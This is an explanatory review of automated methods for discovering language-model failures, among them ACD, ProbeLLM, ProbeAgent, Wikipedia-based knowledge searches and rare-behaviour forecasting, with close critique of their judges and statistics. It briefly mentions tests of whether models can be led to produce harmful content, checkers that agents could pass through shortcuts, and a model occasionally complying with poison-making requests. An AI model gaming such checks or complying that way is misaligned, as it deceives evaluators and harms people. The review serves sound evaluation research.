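The paper reports high agreement between ACD's scoring and human judgments, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines precision (the share of answers ACD scored as correct that people also judged correct) with recall (the share of answers people judged correct that ACD also scored as correct). An earlier abstract of the work, *Beyond Benchmarking*, gave an F1 score of 0.9.

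F1 is a poor measure here because it gives no credit for spotting wrong answers. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would have a precision of about 79%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.88, which is better than ACD's. For someone looking for weak areas, the right-hand column matters most. ACD scored 10.9% of all answers as wrong, but people agreed with only 4.5 of those 10.9 percentage points, so well over half of its reported failures were doubtful. It also missed about four-fifths of the answers that people considered wrong. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is only about 0.16.

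The human reviewers could also be wrong, since they had at most two minutes per task and some tasks were hard. As difficulty rose, the share of answers that reviewers accepted fell steeply, while the share that ACD accepted hardly changed. ACD may have overlooked errors in the harder tasks, or reviewers may have rejected answers they couldn't follow, and only experts with more time could determine which.

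One of the paper's examples suggests that the scoring was too lenient. GPT-4o had to identify a solid from its front, side and top views, and Lu and colleagues present its answer, a square pyramid, as a surprising success. But a square pyramid matches neither the front view nor the side view. No solid could match both, because the front view is 7 units tall (a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top) and the side view is 5 units tall.

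The judge also failed correct answers, such as GPT-4o's solutions of 1 and −2.5 to 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0. Lu and colleagues say the way the program extracts the answer can cause such errors. ACD also gives a score of zero whenever the scoring code crashes, so a bug in the tester's code can count as a failure by the target.

### Starting from mistakes the target has already made

Brown and colleagues' method, task elicitation, starts from a benchmark with known answers. The target model answers the benchmark's questions, and a program saves each answer, whether it was right, and the reasoning trace (the steps the target wrote out to reach the answer). The tester model reads a selection of right and wrong answers, forms a hypothesis about what the target has trouble with, and writes a new question to exploit it. One hypothesis was that DeepSeek-V3 had trouble with how accurate a company's statements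 must be under a merger agreement.

Each new question then has to pass three filters. The target model must get it wrong, a judge model must find no serious error in the question, and its embedding must differ enough from those of the other questions. A run that yields about 50 questions uses roughly a million input tokens (words or pieces of words).

To turn the questions into failure descriptions, a language model lists features of each question and its hypothesis, such as "contains cross-references". The program merges duplicates and then selects features one at a time, each time choosing the one that most helps a small language model predict the text of the whole collection. Brown and colleagues obtained hundreds of descriptions across all subjects.

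This procedure summarizes what the failed questions contain, which isn't necessarily what makes them hard. For example, one of the top ten descriptions for legal questions is that they use the passive voice for neutrality, which is also true of most contracts. The Direct method has the same flaw. Comparing failed questions with passed ones, as D5 does, would help. Brown and colleagues instead compare models, prioritizing descriptions where the models' results don't match their ranking on the original benchmark, such as when a strong model fails and weaker ones succeed.

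The legal reasoning findings come from multiple-choice questions about merger agreements. On these, o3-mini struggled more than the other models with questions full of hypothetical situations. Other reported difficulties involved long lists of exceptions and precise dates. On questions about common misconceptions, o3-mini tended to accept false claims repeated in the question, and GPT-4o confused past laws with current ones. The researchers also tested whether models could be led to produce harmful content.

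### Checking forecasts without knowing the future

Forecasts suit this kind of testing because a tester can show that they contradict each other before anyone knows what will happen. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a drug will be approved, a 60% chance that the maker's shares will rise if it is, and a 50% chance that both will happen. The first two numbers imply a 30% chance of both, so at least one of the three must be wrong.

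Brown and colleagues measure the size of the contradiction as

violation = |ab − c| ÷ √(ab[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)] + c(1 − c) + β)

where a is the probability of the first event, b is the probability of the second if the first happens, c is the probability of both, and β is a small constant. In the example, the top is 0.2 and the bottom is about 0.63, so the violation is 0.32.

The target first answers 100 existing sets of questions, and the tester studies the 10 with the worst contradictions. The tester then writes new sets on related topics until 30 of them score above 0.30. The target makes five forecasts for each question, which reduces the effect of random variation.

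A stronger tester found much larger contradictions. When GPT-4o was the target, the average violation was 0.62 with DeepSeek-R1 as the tester and 0.33 with Llama-3.1-70B. When Llama-3.1-70B was the target, the average was 0.71 with DeepSeek-R1 as the tester and 0.37 with Llama-3.1-70B itself.

This evidence doesn't fully support the descriptions. For example, Brown and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet links quantum computing too closely with artificial general intelligence, but a contradiction shows only that the probabilities are inconsistent, not which one is wrong. In the drug example, the 60% could be reasonable and the 50% for both events too high. Forecasts can also be consistent but inaccurate, so this test finds only some of a model's forecasting errors.

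### Reasoning traces and transfer

As the tester, GPT-4o wrote harder legal questions when it had the target's reasoning traces. The traces didn't help it write harder questions about misconceptions or about how polite a remark is in different languages. This is probably because a trace about a contract shows the step where the target misread a clause, while believing a popular myth may involve hardly any steps.

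Questions written to be hard for a strong model, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, were usually hard for weaker ones like Llama 3.1 70B as well. The legal questions were hard for an especially wide range of models. Forecasting questions written for o1-mini were an exception and were unusually easy for other models. Brown and colleagues suspect that o1-mini is a weak forecaster despite its strong benchmark results, and that the tester therefore didn't need hard questions to make it fail.

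If every model fails a question, the models may share a weakness, or the answer key may be wrong. A sample legal question in the paper's appendix shows how a key can be wrong. The contract clause requires a company's statements to be true, "except for" inaccuracies too small to have a serious effect on the company. According to the tester's key, the statements must be accurate in all respects, "without regard to any exceptions". A target that read the clause correctly would be marked wrong. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets are noisier than standard benchmarks.

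### Searching an encyclopedia for gaps

A tester that writes questions from a source text doesn't have to rely on its own knowledge. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* to search Wikipedia for facts that a model doesn't know. Their collection had 28.8 million paragraphs, too many to test one by one.

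Stochastic error ascent assumes that errors cluster by subject. It starts with 40 paragraphs drawn from 13 broad categories. For each paragraph, GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions and rewords them, making 25 in all. If the target model gets more than half of them wrong, the program looks for similar paragraphs elsewhere in Wikipedia and tests the model on 40 of those next. It also tracks which paragraph led to which, and drops any starting point whose successors turn out to be easy.

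Twenty steps produce 20,000 questions, which cost about $30 to write for each target model. The error rate averaged 38% across eight models, compared with 30% for AutoBencher, an earlier system that also builds tests from Wikipedia. When the researchers chose paragraphs at random instead, the error rate barely rose during the search, so the assumption that errors cluster seems right.

Song and colleagues also report finding about 40 times as many errors as ACD on the same budget. That comparison means little because ACD wasn't designed to look for obscure facts, and because they counted failed tasks for ACD but failed paragraphs for their own method.

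The summaries of what the models don't know are less impressive than the search. Two of them, "Issues in Pattern Recognition" and "Over-reliance on Assumptions and Generalizations", are too vague to be useful as warnings.

Five college students checked 1,000 of the questions and found that every answer was present and correct in its paragraph. This is good evidence that GPT-4o copied the facts accurately, but the target model answers without the paragraph. A question such as "In what year did the club move to its new stadium?" has a clear answer only for someone reading the article. The check also wouldn't reveal a second option that is correct for reasons the paragraph doesn't mention.

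Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested every item instead of searching for failures. They took 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and asked five open models about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight in English. A fact counted as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the answers were right. Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown.

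The models mostly lacked the same facts. For two models from different families, the facts unknown to both made up 75% to 91% of those unknown to at least one. Much of this overlap would be expected by chance, since two models that each missed a random 80% of the facts would overlap by 67%. Still, using one model's list of unknown facts to predict another's worked 4 to 22 percentage points better than assuming that every fact was unknown. A developer could therefore use an older model's list to decide what to ask a new model first.

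The marking was a bigger problem than the answer keys. An audit of 1,500 keys found none that the source text contradicted, but the program that compared answers with the keys misjudged an estimated 4.6% to 13.4% of answers, mostly by rejecting correct ones. In a pilot with 200 facts, adding alternative names to the keys raised the number a model seemed to know in English from 6 to 30, so the researchers would otherwise have reported 24 gaps in its knowledge that didn't exist.

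### False failures become more common as models improve

A judge that was accurate enough to test one model may not be accurate enough to test a better one, because false failures make up a larger share of those it reports. Suppose a judge catches every real failure but wrongly fails 5% of good answers. If the target gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, the judge reports 335 failures, and about 10% of them are false. If a better target gets only 20 wrong, the same judge reports 69 failures, and 71% of them are false.

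Cheng and colleagues had three people check a sample of 150 AutoDetect test cases, although Huang and colleagues criticize the system for relying on unvalidated ones. The reviewers considered 98.0% of the questions reasonable and 87.3% of GPT-4's reference answers correct, and they agreed with 88.7% of its decisions about whether the target model had failed. Cheng and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B failed 10.2% of the instruction-following questions. That is less than the 11.3% of decisions that the reviewers disputed overall, so a large part of those failures could be marking errors. The sample is too small to give a separate error rate for that model.

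An adaptive search can make this problem worse. Even a perfect model fails a question with a wrong answer key, so the tester will treat that question as a success and write more like it. If lists of sports results tend to produce ambiguous questions, a search like Song and colleagues' could use many of its questions on sports results without finding any gaps in the target's knowledge. A rising failure rate during a search is therefore weak evidence that the search is working, unless someone also checks the later questions.

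Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, tried to keep the search for failures from influencing the grading. Their system tests assistants that answer questions about meetings. A planner chooses what kind of reasoning to test, such as remembering who said what, and a second component writes a natural question about the transcript. The judge receives only the transcript, the question and the answer, because knowing that a question was designed to expose a weakness might bias it towards finding one.

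The adaptive search found failures in 7.1% of its questions, compared with 2.9% for random probing. The failure rate was 5.2% for GPT-5.2-chat and 15.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. Overconfident paraphrases, unjustified quantities and statements attributed to the wrong speaker made up over 60% of the failures.

On 90 test answers, 85% of the failures the judge flagged were real, and it caught 81% of the real failures. But the reference ratings came from another model, Claude Sonnet 4, acting as three independent judges, and the researchers then audited its ratings. The test also included deliberately damaged answers, so failures were probably much more common than in the search. At a failure rate of 5%, even a few false alarms per hundred good answers would sharply lower the 85% figure. Because GPT-5.2 was both the tester and the judge, both could make the same mistake about a transcript.

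Other 2026 systems use more elaborate methods to produce questions. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains a model by trial and error to write questions that an image-processing model answers incorrectly. It found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, though another model checked the results. *FailureScope* (2026) uses 1,098 generated tasks, graded from easy to hard, to test for 15 known groups of weaknesses. It uses another 105 to test whether small changes to a task affect the result.

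### Marking work that the tester couldn't do itself

If GPT-4 writes the reference answers, a better model will lose points whenever it is right and GPT-4 is wrong. A developer testing the strongest model available has no stronger model to write the answers. Lu and colleagues argue that recognizing a good solution is often easier than producing one. This is true of a sudoku but less clearly true of a legal argument, where an error may be as hard to notice as to avoid.

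For some subjects, the tester can start from the answer. To test whether a model can factor large numbers, the tester can multiply two primes and ask the model for the factors, so it knows the answer without having to factor anything. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) adapts ACD's instructions so that the tester also writes code to compute the correct answer. Source texts and consistency checks also reduce the dependence on the tester's own ability. None of these methods can be used to grade a business plan or medical advice, where there may be no single right answer.

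People can still check the reported failures, which are usually a small part of the total. In the GPT-4o run, there would be about 145 to check (10.9% of 1,330 families). Lu and colleagues' entire survey cost only $329, although difficult subjects would need better-paid experts. Checking the reported failures removes false ones, but to find real failures that a lenient judge passed, someone would also have to check a sample of the passes.

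## Searching under a fixed budget and checking that failures recur

Every test costs money to write, run and mark, so testers have to decide how to use a limited number of tests. After finding one failure, a tester can ask similar questions to see whether there is a pattern, or move to another subject to look for a different weakness. ProbeLLM, a system by Huang and colleagues, chooses between these options automatically for questions with definite answers. ProbeAgent, a newer system from many of the same researchers, also checks whether a suspected cause leads to the same error in new tasks.

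### Deciding which tests to repeat

Deciding how to allocate a fixed budget is simplest when the tests already exist. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) used 70 airline customer-service scenarios, such as changing a flight or cancelling a booking. Each scenario needs several attempts because an agent can succeed once and fail the next time. The researchers replayed the recorded results of 824 attempts by an agent based on GPT-4o to compare ways of allocating a smaller budget.

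They gave each scenario an impact score for the harm a failure could do, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action. Their main method uses Thompson sampling. Before each attempt, a program draws a random failure rate for every scenario from the rates that are plausible given its results so far, multiplies each draw by the impact score, and runs the scenario with the highest product. A scenario with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so it sometimes gets a high draw and another attempt. The program also predicts failure rates from features such as whether a scenario involves payment. It counts each prediction as two attempts, much as Shan and colleagues count a forecast as four graded answers.

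With 50 attempts, this method collected 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a search with perfect hindsight would have found, compared with 25% for spreading the attempts evenly. A simpler rule achieved most of that gain, reaching 82% by multiplying the impact score by the failure rate observed so far and picking a scenario at random one time in ten. The method's advantage over an even spread shrank as the budget grew. With 700 attempts, the even spread found 81%, while the method found nearly everything.

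These percentages count every failed attempt, including repeated failures at the same scenario. The main method scored an average of 215 points from 50 attempts. A failure is worth at most 5 points, so an average of at least 43 attempts must have failed, and the method probably used many of its attempts on scenarios that the agent had already failed. A tenth failure at cancelling a booking adds little to a list of weak areas. Fifty attempts also can't cover 70 scenarios, and Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few attempts is unexamined, not "verified safe".

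### How ProbeLLM chooses its next question

ProbeLLM has no fixed list of tests. It begins with benchmark questions that the target model gets wrong and writes new questions based on them. The program keeps the questions in two trees, one for broad search and one for local search, and each new question becomes a branch of the question it came from. A round works as follows:

1. The program chooses between broad and local search.
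2. It moves down the chosen tree, picking one branch at each level, until it reaches a question with room for another branch.
3. A tester model writes a new question. In a local search, it makes a small change to the question it has reached, such as replacing a name. In a broad search, it sees typical questions from the subjects covered so far and writes one on a different subject.
4. The tester works out a reference answer, using Python code for calculations or a web search for facts.
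5. The target answers, and a judge model compares the answer with the reference.
6. The program adds the result to the counts of tests and failures for every question along the path it took.

The *Core Concepts* page of ProbeLLM's documentation gives the example of a model that names London as the capital of France. Local search might reword the question or offer Berlin, Paris and Rome as options. If the known failures are on questions about motion, heat and light, broad search might try questions about quantum entanglement or astrophysics.

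The program makes its choices in steps 1 and 2 by calculating a score for each option and taking the highest:

score = failures ÷ tests + β × √(ln(parent's tests) ÷ tests)

The first part is the failure rate observed in that branch. The second is a bonus for branches with few tests, weighted by β. Suppose β is 0.5 and the parent has had 12 tests, 10 in branch A and 2 in branch B.

| Branch | Failures | Tests | Failure rate | Bonus | Score |
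|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.06 |

The program chooses B, even though A has the higher failure rate, because two tests are too few to show how weak the target is there. If the target fails the next question in B, B's score rises to 1.13 and the program stays with it. If the target gets the question right, the score drops to 0.80 and the program goes back to A. If the weight β were below about 0.16, the program would have chosen A from the start.

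Huang and colleagues want a search to find many different failure modes, with enough examples of each. But the rule scores the twentieth example of a known failure mode as highly as the first example of a new one, so any variety has to come from the instructions for broad search and the bonus, which eventually sends the program back to neglected branches.

The formula may also matter less than the model that writes the tests. Khairy and colleagues used a similar formula, with a bonus weight of 1, to help their planner decide what kind of reasoning to test in meeting assistants. When they removed the formula but kept the planner, the share of questions that exposed a failure fell from 7.1% to 6.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Replacing the planner's choices with random ones cut the share to 2.9%. In that system, most of the improvement over random choices seems to come from the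 planner, a language model that reads the earlier results.

### From separate failures to failure modes

After ProbeLLM's search ends, GPT-5.2 describes how each wrong answer differs from the reference answer. ProbeLLM then makes one embedding from the question and this description, so two failures on the same subject can end up far apart if the target model made different mistakes. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN groups failures that lie close together and leaves out isolated ones.

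To describe a group, a language model reads a few typical failures from the group's center and some from its edge, each edge failure paired with the most similar question that the target got right. In the fractions example from the start, the failures 1/2 + 1/3 and 2/5 + 1/4 might suggest the description "adding fractions". A success such as 1/5 + 2/5 shows that this is too broad and that the description should specify different denominators. For very small groups, the model reads all the failures but no successes, so the descriptions are more likely to be too broad.

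One of the published descriptions concerns a model that was asked to design a database for a library. The model created a separate table for authors but also kept an author column in the table of books, so a change to an author's name could leave the two tables in conflict. Anyone can check this part against the model's answer. The description also attributes the error to copying common templates without checking the rules, but this is a guess, and ProbeLLM does not test it.

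Across five target models, the share of failures that didn't fit any group ranged from 32% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HDBSCAN labels these failures as noise, but they may still be real. Each could be a rare mistake, the first example of a failure mode that the search didn't follow up, or the result of a faulty question. A developer who reads only the group descriptions would miss them.

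Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that local search can confirm a failure mode from a single failure. It assumes that similar questions also fail at some minimum rate. If that rate is 30%, five independent questions have an 83% chance of producing at least one more failure. But a search around an isolated failure has to check whether similar questions fail, so it can't assume that they do. A second failure also wouldn't show that both had the same cause.

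The groups depend partly on the settings of the clustering algorithm. Huang and colleagues varied two of these settings and looked at pairs of failures that shared a group at least once. On average, such a pair stayed together under 82% of the settings for the most stable of four target models, but only 55% for the least stable. They call this consistently high, which overstates the lower figure.

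### What ProbeLLM found

The main experiments covered 12 target models and took starting questions from five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), SuperGLUE (language understanding), MBPP (short Python programs), HellaSwag (everyday situations) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). GPT-5.2 wrote 100 new questions for each combination of model and benchmark. Error rates ranged from 31% for GPT-OSS-20B on questions derived from SuperGLUE to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B on those derived from MBPP.

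Huang and colleagues also ran their own version of AutoDetect, the exam-style system described earlier, using the same tester and targeting Llama-3.1-8B.

| Starting benchmark | AutoDetect: error rate | ProbeLLM: error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE | 38% | 71% |
| MBPP | 46% | 90% |
| HellaSwag | 45% | 75% |
| TruthfulQA | 56% | 78% |

ProbeLLM was clearly better at producing questions that this model gets wrong. This may be partly because AutoDetect ran for at most three rounds, while ProbeLLM could keep building on the failures it found. In ProbeLLM, questions deeper in the tree had higher error rates on four of the five benchmarks. Huang and colleagues describe the comparison as a reference point because the two systems have different aims. A high error rate also isn't the real goal, since a search could reach 100% by repeating one failed question.

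For variety, the researchers compared the groups of failures from ProbeLLM with groups made from the same models' failures on the original benchmarks.

| Target model | Benchmark failures: groups | Average size | ProbeLLM failures: groups | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30.3 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 60.3 | 19 | 12.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114.0 | 11 | 13.6 |
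| Ministral-14B | 6 | 25.0 | 18 | 10.6 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the groups contain about 240 failures in both cases, so ProbeLLM didn't get its extra groups by finding more failures. But local search produces many near-duplicate questions, which form small, tight groups, so some of the 19 groups may reflect how the tester wrote the questions more than how many kinds of mistake the model makes.

The researchers also mixed equal numbers of failures from the two sources and clustered them together. Few clusters contained failures from both. ProbeLLM may have found weaknesses that the benchmarks missed, but the clustering could also have separated the questions by writing style. To check, people would have to compare the mistakes in the two sets.

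Across the 12 targets, models with higher error rates also had more groups (a correlation of 0.86). Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the number of groups measures how varied a model's failures are. But each model faced the same number of tests, so models with higher error rates also gave the algorithm more failures to group. If a newer model has fewer groups, that is therefore only weak evidence that whole kinds of error have disappeared.

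Five computer science students checked the output. They considered 93.6% of the questions answerable, 96.4% unambiguous and 93.6% of the reference answers correct, and they agreed with all of the judge's decisions in their sample. These are good results for generated questions, but if a model's error rate is 31%, the roughly 6% of reference answers that the students considered faulty could account for up to a fifth of its failures.

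The students also saw sets of five failures, four from one group and one from another. They picked out the odd one 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the groups are easy to tell apart. But a person could often spot the odd one by its subject without knowing whether the other four shared a cause. The students rated the descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 for accuracy, detail and usefulness, on scales from 1 to 5.

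A test cost less than $0.10 on average for every benchmark and type of search, so all 500 tests of one model would cost less than $50.

### Why these aren't failure rates in use

The program chose each question because Llama-3.1-8B had answered similar ones wrongly, or because the subject was new. The model's 86% error rate on these questions therefore can't be taken as its error rate on exam questions in general, or on whatever else people ask it, since users choose their questions for other reasons.

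Suppose 95% of the requests to a model are routine, and it fails 2% of those. The other 5% are unusual, and it fails 60% of those. Overall, it fails 4.9% of requests. In a search that draws 80% of its questions from the unusual group, the error rate would be 48%. If unusual requests made up half of actual use, the model would fail 31% of requests, but the error rate in the search would still be 48% because it doesn't depend on how often people make each kind of request.

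The error rate also depends on which model writes the tests. Averaged over four benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error rate of 31% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the questions, 44% with GPT-5.2 and 56% with Llama 3.3 70B. Llama produced the highest rate despite being weaker than Claude, which seems at odds with Huang and colleagues' conclusion that stronger testers expose more severe failures. Llama may have written more faulty questions, which would raise the error rate without revealing anything about Gemini.

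The length of the search matters too. Khairy and colleagues' planner found no more failures than random selection in the first round, but by the 15th it had found 3.5 times as many. A report that a model failed 7% of a search's questions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the search ran and how it chose the questions.

Error rates from separate searches are unreliable for comparing models because each model faces different questions. Asking all the models the same questions is fairer, but the result still depends on where the questions came from. Khairy and colleagues collected 1,047 questions that at least one of three OpenAI models had failed, then tested five models on them. GPT-5.2-chat had failed 5.2% of the questions in its own search but failed 32.4% of this collection. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from another developer, failed 48.2% of it.

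Only 124 of the questions (11.8%) caused all five models to fail, and GPT-5.2-chat failed just 17% to 20% of the questions from the searches of the two weaker OpenAI models.

Even random tests don't measure how often a system fails in use unless they are drawn from actual use. *Where World Models Break* (2026) describes a search for failures in world models, which predict how an environment will change. With 64 tries, random search found a large enough error to count in 10.9% of runs, compared with 54.7% for the paper's adaptive method. The paper notes that the random-search figure "does not estimate failure prevalence under deployment". The candidates came from a prepared collection, which may not resemble the inputs the system would receive in use.

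### Testing a suspected cause

Explaining a failure is harder when an agent has taken dozens of steps. An agent here means a language model together with its harness, the software that manages its instructions, runs its commands and decides when to stop. If a report is missing at the end, the agent may have been unable to do the calculation, stopped before saving the result, or tried to save it and failed. Each problem needs a different repair. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by turning an explanation into a prediction that the agent should make the same error in other tasks with the same trigger.

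The paper's main example is an agent that calculates a total but never saves the report. ProbeAgent handles it as follows:

1. GPT-5.6-sol starts from a benchmark task that the agent has failed and builds a new test from it. The agent has to analyze a data file, calculate a total and save a report. The test includes a working environment, a program that checks the result, and a reference solution.
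2. The program runs the reference solution, which must pass, and an agent that does nothing, which must fail. A separate session of GPT-5.6-sol reads the test and looks for shortcuts, unstated requirements and leaked solutions.
3. The agent calculates the total and stops. The checker finds no report. GPT-5.6-sol reads the record of the run and proposes an explanation: after the calculation, the agent left out the step of saving the file that the task required.
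4. GPT-5.6-sol builds *sibling tasks*, which keep the suspected trigger but change the setting. One might ask for the result of a database query in a different file format. The agent still has to work something out and then save it. Each sibling task goes through the same checks as the first test.
5. The same agent attempts each sibling task three times, and a judge model looks for the same error. A wrong total doesn't count, and neither does an unsuccessful attempt to save.
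6. The program counts the sibling tasks in which the error recurred and gives the explanation one of four verdicts.
7. After the search, the program groups failures with similar explanations. GPT-5.6-sol describes this group as agents that finish the calculation without delivering the required file. The description has to fit every failure in the group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it, such as a failed attempt to save.

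| Sibling tasks tested | Where the error recurred | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | At least two-thirds of them | Agent behavior |
| Three or more | Some, but fewer than two-thirds | Weak |
| Three or more | None | Task-specific |
| Fewer than three | Anywhere or nowhere | Unverified |

An error counts as recurring in a sibling task if it appears in any attempt at that task. Suppose the agent forgets to save the file in one of three attempts at the first sibling task, all three at the second and none at the third. The error has recurred in two of the three tasks, so the verdict is agent behavior, even though the agent saved the file in five of its nine attempts.

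This makes the rule fairly lenient. If an agent makes an error in 30% of attempts, independently each time, three sibling tasks with three attempts each would lead to a verdict of agent behavior 73% of the time. For an error that occurs in 10% of attempts, the figure is 18%. Both errors may be worth repairing, but a developer can't tell from the verdict which one they have.

ProbeAgent also has to divide its budget between new failures and repeat tests. When it finds a new type of failure, it adds three sibling tasks to the queue. After building three sibling tasks in a row, it has to build an ordinary test in whichever category has the fewest so far. Huang and colleagues chose this simple rule because building an environment takes a lot of resources, so a search includes only tens of them. With 30 tests, ProbeLLM's formula with a weight of 1 would give a branch tried twice a bonus of 1.3,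 which is more than the highest possible failure rate of 1.

### What ProbeAgent found

The researchers tested 22 configurations, made from 15 models and seven harnesses, in 347 generated environments. They collected 1,244 failures, which the program sorted into 565 groups. For 536 of the groups, GPT-5.6-sol found a description that met the requirements.

Some of the descriptions are specific enough to suggest a repair. In one group, the agent kept planning a command without ever issuing it. In another, it kept researching until the run ended and never created the file it had to deliver. In a third, it handed a customer over to a human but left out the closing steps. A conventional set of eight error categories would have put many such failures under "incomplete". In a comparison on 961 failures, that category held 264, which ProbeAgent divided among 163 groups.

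But 361 of the 565 groups contain only one failure. A single failure isn't a recurring error, however precise its description, so the study found far fewer failure modes than descriptions. The variety of tasks was also limited. The researchers started from 14 benchmark tasks, and five of them supplied about 94% of the groups in a breakdown of 16 of the configurations.

Two people judged the descriptions for 30 failures. For each failure, they saw its own group's description and a similar one from another group, without knowing which was which. They accepted the group's own description 90.0% of the time and rejected the other 83.3% of the time. The descriptions are therefore usually accurate, though some neighboring groups may cover the same error. With only 30 failures, both percentages are rough.

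Out of 1,451 rounds of building, running the reference solution and the inactive agent ruled out 349 drafts, and the reviewing model rejected another 638 that had passed those runs. The most common fault was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the work. The checks still missed some faults. When the researchers examined 20 of the finished environments by hand, one had a wrong expected answer, and six had either a wrong answer or an ambiguous output format. Some checkers required exact spacing that the instructions never mentioned, so an agent could fail without making a mistake that matters.

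The number of groups is also a poor way to compare agents, because it depends partly on how many failures the search collected. The search found 35 groups among 72 failures for GLM-5 and six among 11 for its successor, GLM-5.2. When the researchers ran both agents on a fixed set of tasks, the difference between them was small enough to be chance (p = 0.45). That comparison used only 18 attempts per agent, so it can't rule out a real improvement.

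### How many explanations held up

The search produced 239 explanations that were candidates for repeat tests, and the budget allowed tests of 119. The table shows the results.

| Result | Explanations | Share of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| The error recurred in no sibling task | 48 | 40.3% |
| It recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 | 21.8% |
| It recurred in at least two-thirds (agent behavior) | 20 | 16.8% |
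| Fewer than three sibling tasks were available | 25 | 21.0% |

Of the 94 explanations with enough sibling tasks to reach a verdict, about a fifth met the standard for agent behavior, and half described failures that didn't recur. This result is the strongest reason to run repeat tests. All of these explanations came from a capable model that had read the full record of a failed run, and clustering would have treated them alike. A developer who accepted them without further tests could have spent most of their effort on errors that rarely or never came back.

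Repeat tests can also miss recurring errors. An agent that makes an error in 10% of its attempts has a 39% chance of avoiding it in nine attempts. "Task-specific" is too strong a label for some of the 48 explanations, because the agent may have avoided the error by chance or the sibling tasks may have been easier than the original.

Only 161 of the 565 groups are linked to a repeat test, and only 33 to one with a verdict of agent behavior. For the other 404, the description is based on the recorded failures and a language model's account of them. Group size isn't a good substitute for a repeat test, because the program adds failures from sibling tasks to the groups. A failure that prompted more repeat tests therefore had more chances to have other failures added to its group.

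GPT-5.6-sol built the tests, reviewed them, explained the failures and judged whether the errors recurred. If its explanation of a failure was wrong, it could build sibling tasks around the same explanation and then find the supposed error in the results. People checked the final descriptions but not the judgments about recurrence. Having people check a sample of those judgments would be a useful next step.

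A recurring error may also come from a part of the agent other than the model. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of time in 46% of attempts with the Terminus 2 harness, compared with 12% to 13% with three other harnesses. If a report is missing, the agent may have run out of time, which a longer limit may fix, or it may not have saved the report, which may call for a better instruction or a different model. Running the same model in another harness can help to distinguish these causes.

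Above all, repeat tests don't show that the suspected trigger causes the error. ProbeAgent keeps the trigger and changes the rest of the task, which shows whether the error recurs in other settings. To test the trigger, a researcher would also have to remove it and see whether the error goes away. In the example, the researcher could give the agent the finished total and ask it only to save it in a report. If the agent still failed to create the file, the calculation wasn't the cause.

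## From test failures to failures in use

An error that recurs in every repeat test may still be rare in use, because few people ask for the task that triggers it. An error that no test has revealed can also appear thousands of times once millions of people use the model. Error rates from an adaptive search don't measure how often users will meet a failure, so a developer who wants to estimate this needs to test the model on requests like the ones users will make.

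### What 1,000 clean tests can rule out

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 requests drawn at random from all those that users will make, and the model handles every one correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which is 37% for a failure rate of 0.1% but only 5% for a rate of 0.3%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%, but not that it is zero. If a model passes all of n tests, where n is large, the limit is about 3/n.

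If the model then receives 100 million requests, a rate of 0.3% would mean 300,000 failures. The true number could be far lower, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the upper limit to 100 failures would take three million clean tests.

The limit also depends on how the developer chose and marked the tests. Suppose all 1,000 were in English, but 2% of users' requests are in languages in which the model fails 30% of the time. Those requests would cause 600,000 failures, twice the supposed maximum, and more English tests would not reveal them. If the 1,000 tests are 50 questions in 20 wordings each, they may provide little more evidence than 50 tests, which would put the limit near 6%. And if the judge misses four-fifths of the wrong answers, as ACD's seems to have done, the limit rises from 0.3% to 1.5%.

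### Extrapolating from near misses

A model can pass a test and still come close to failing it. For example, it might refuse a request for poison-making instructions 999 times out of 1,000 and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such near misses to forecast failures in sets of queries much larger than those tested.

They call the chance that a query produces a given behavior the query's *elicitation probability*, which is 0.1% in this example. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger collection of queries is likely to contain higher ones. Jones and colleagues found that these top probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the collection grows. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by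 a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the method assumes that it will shrink by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability of at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

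If one query in n has a probability of at least Q(n), then −log Q(n) is proportional to n^(−k) for some constant k. To estimate k, the researchers convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare each score is. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions, but not all.

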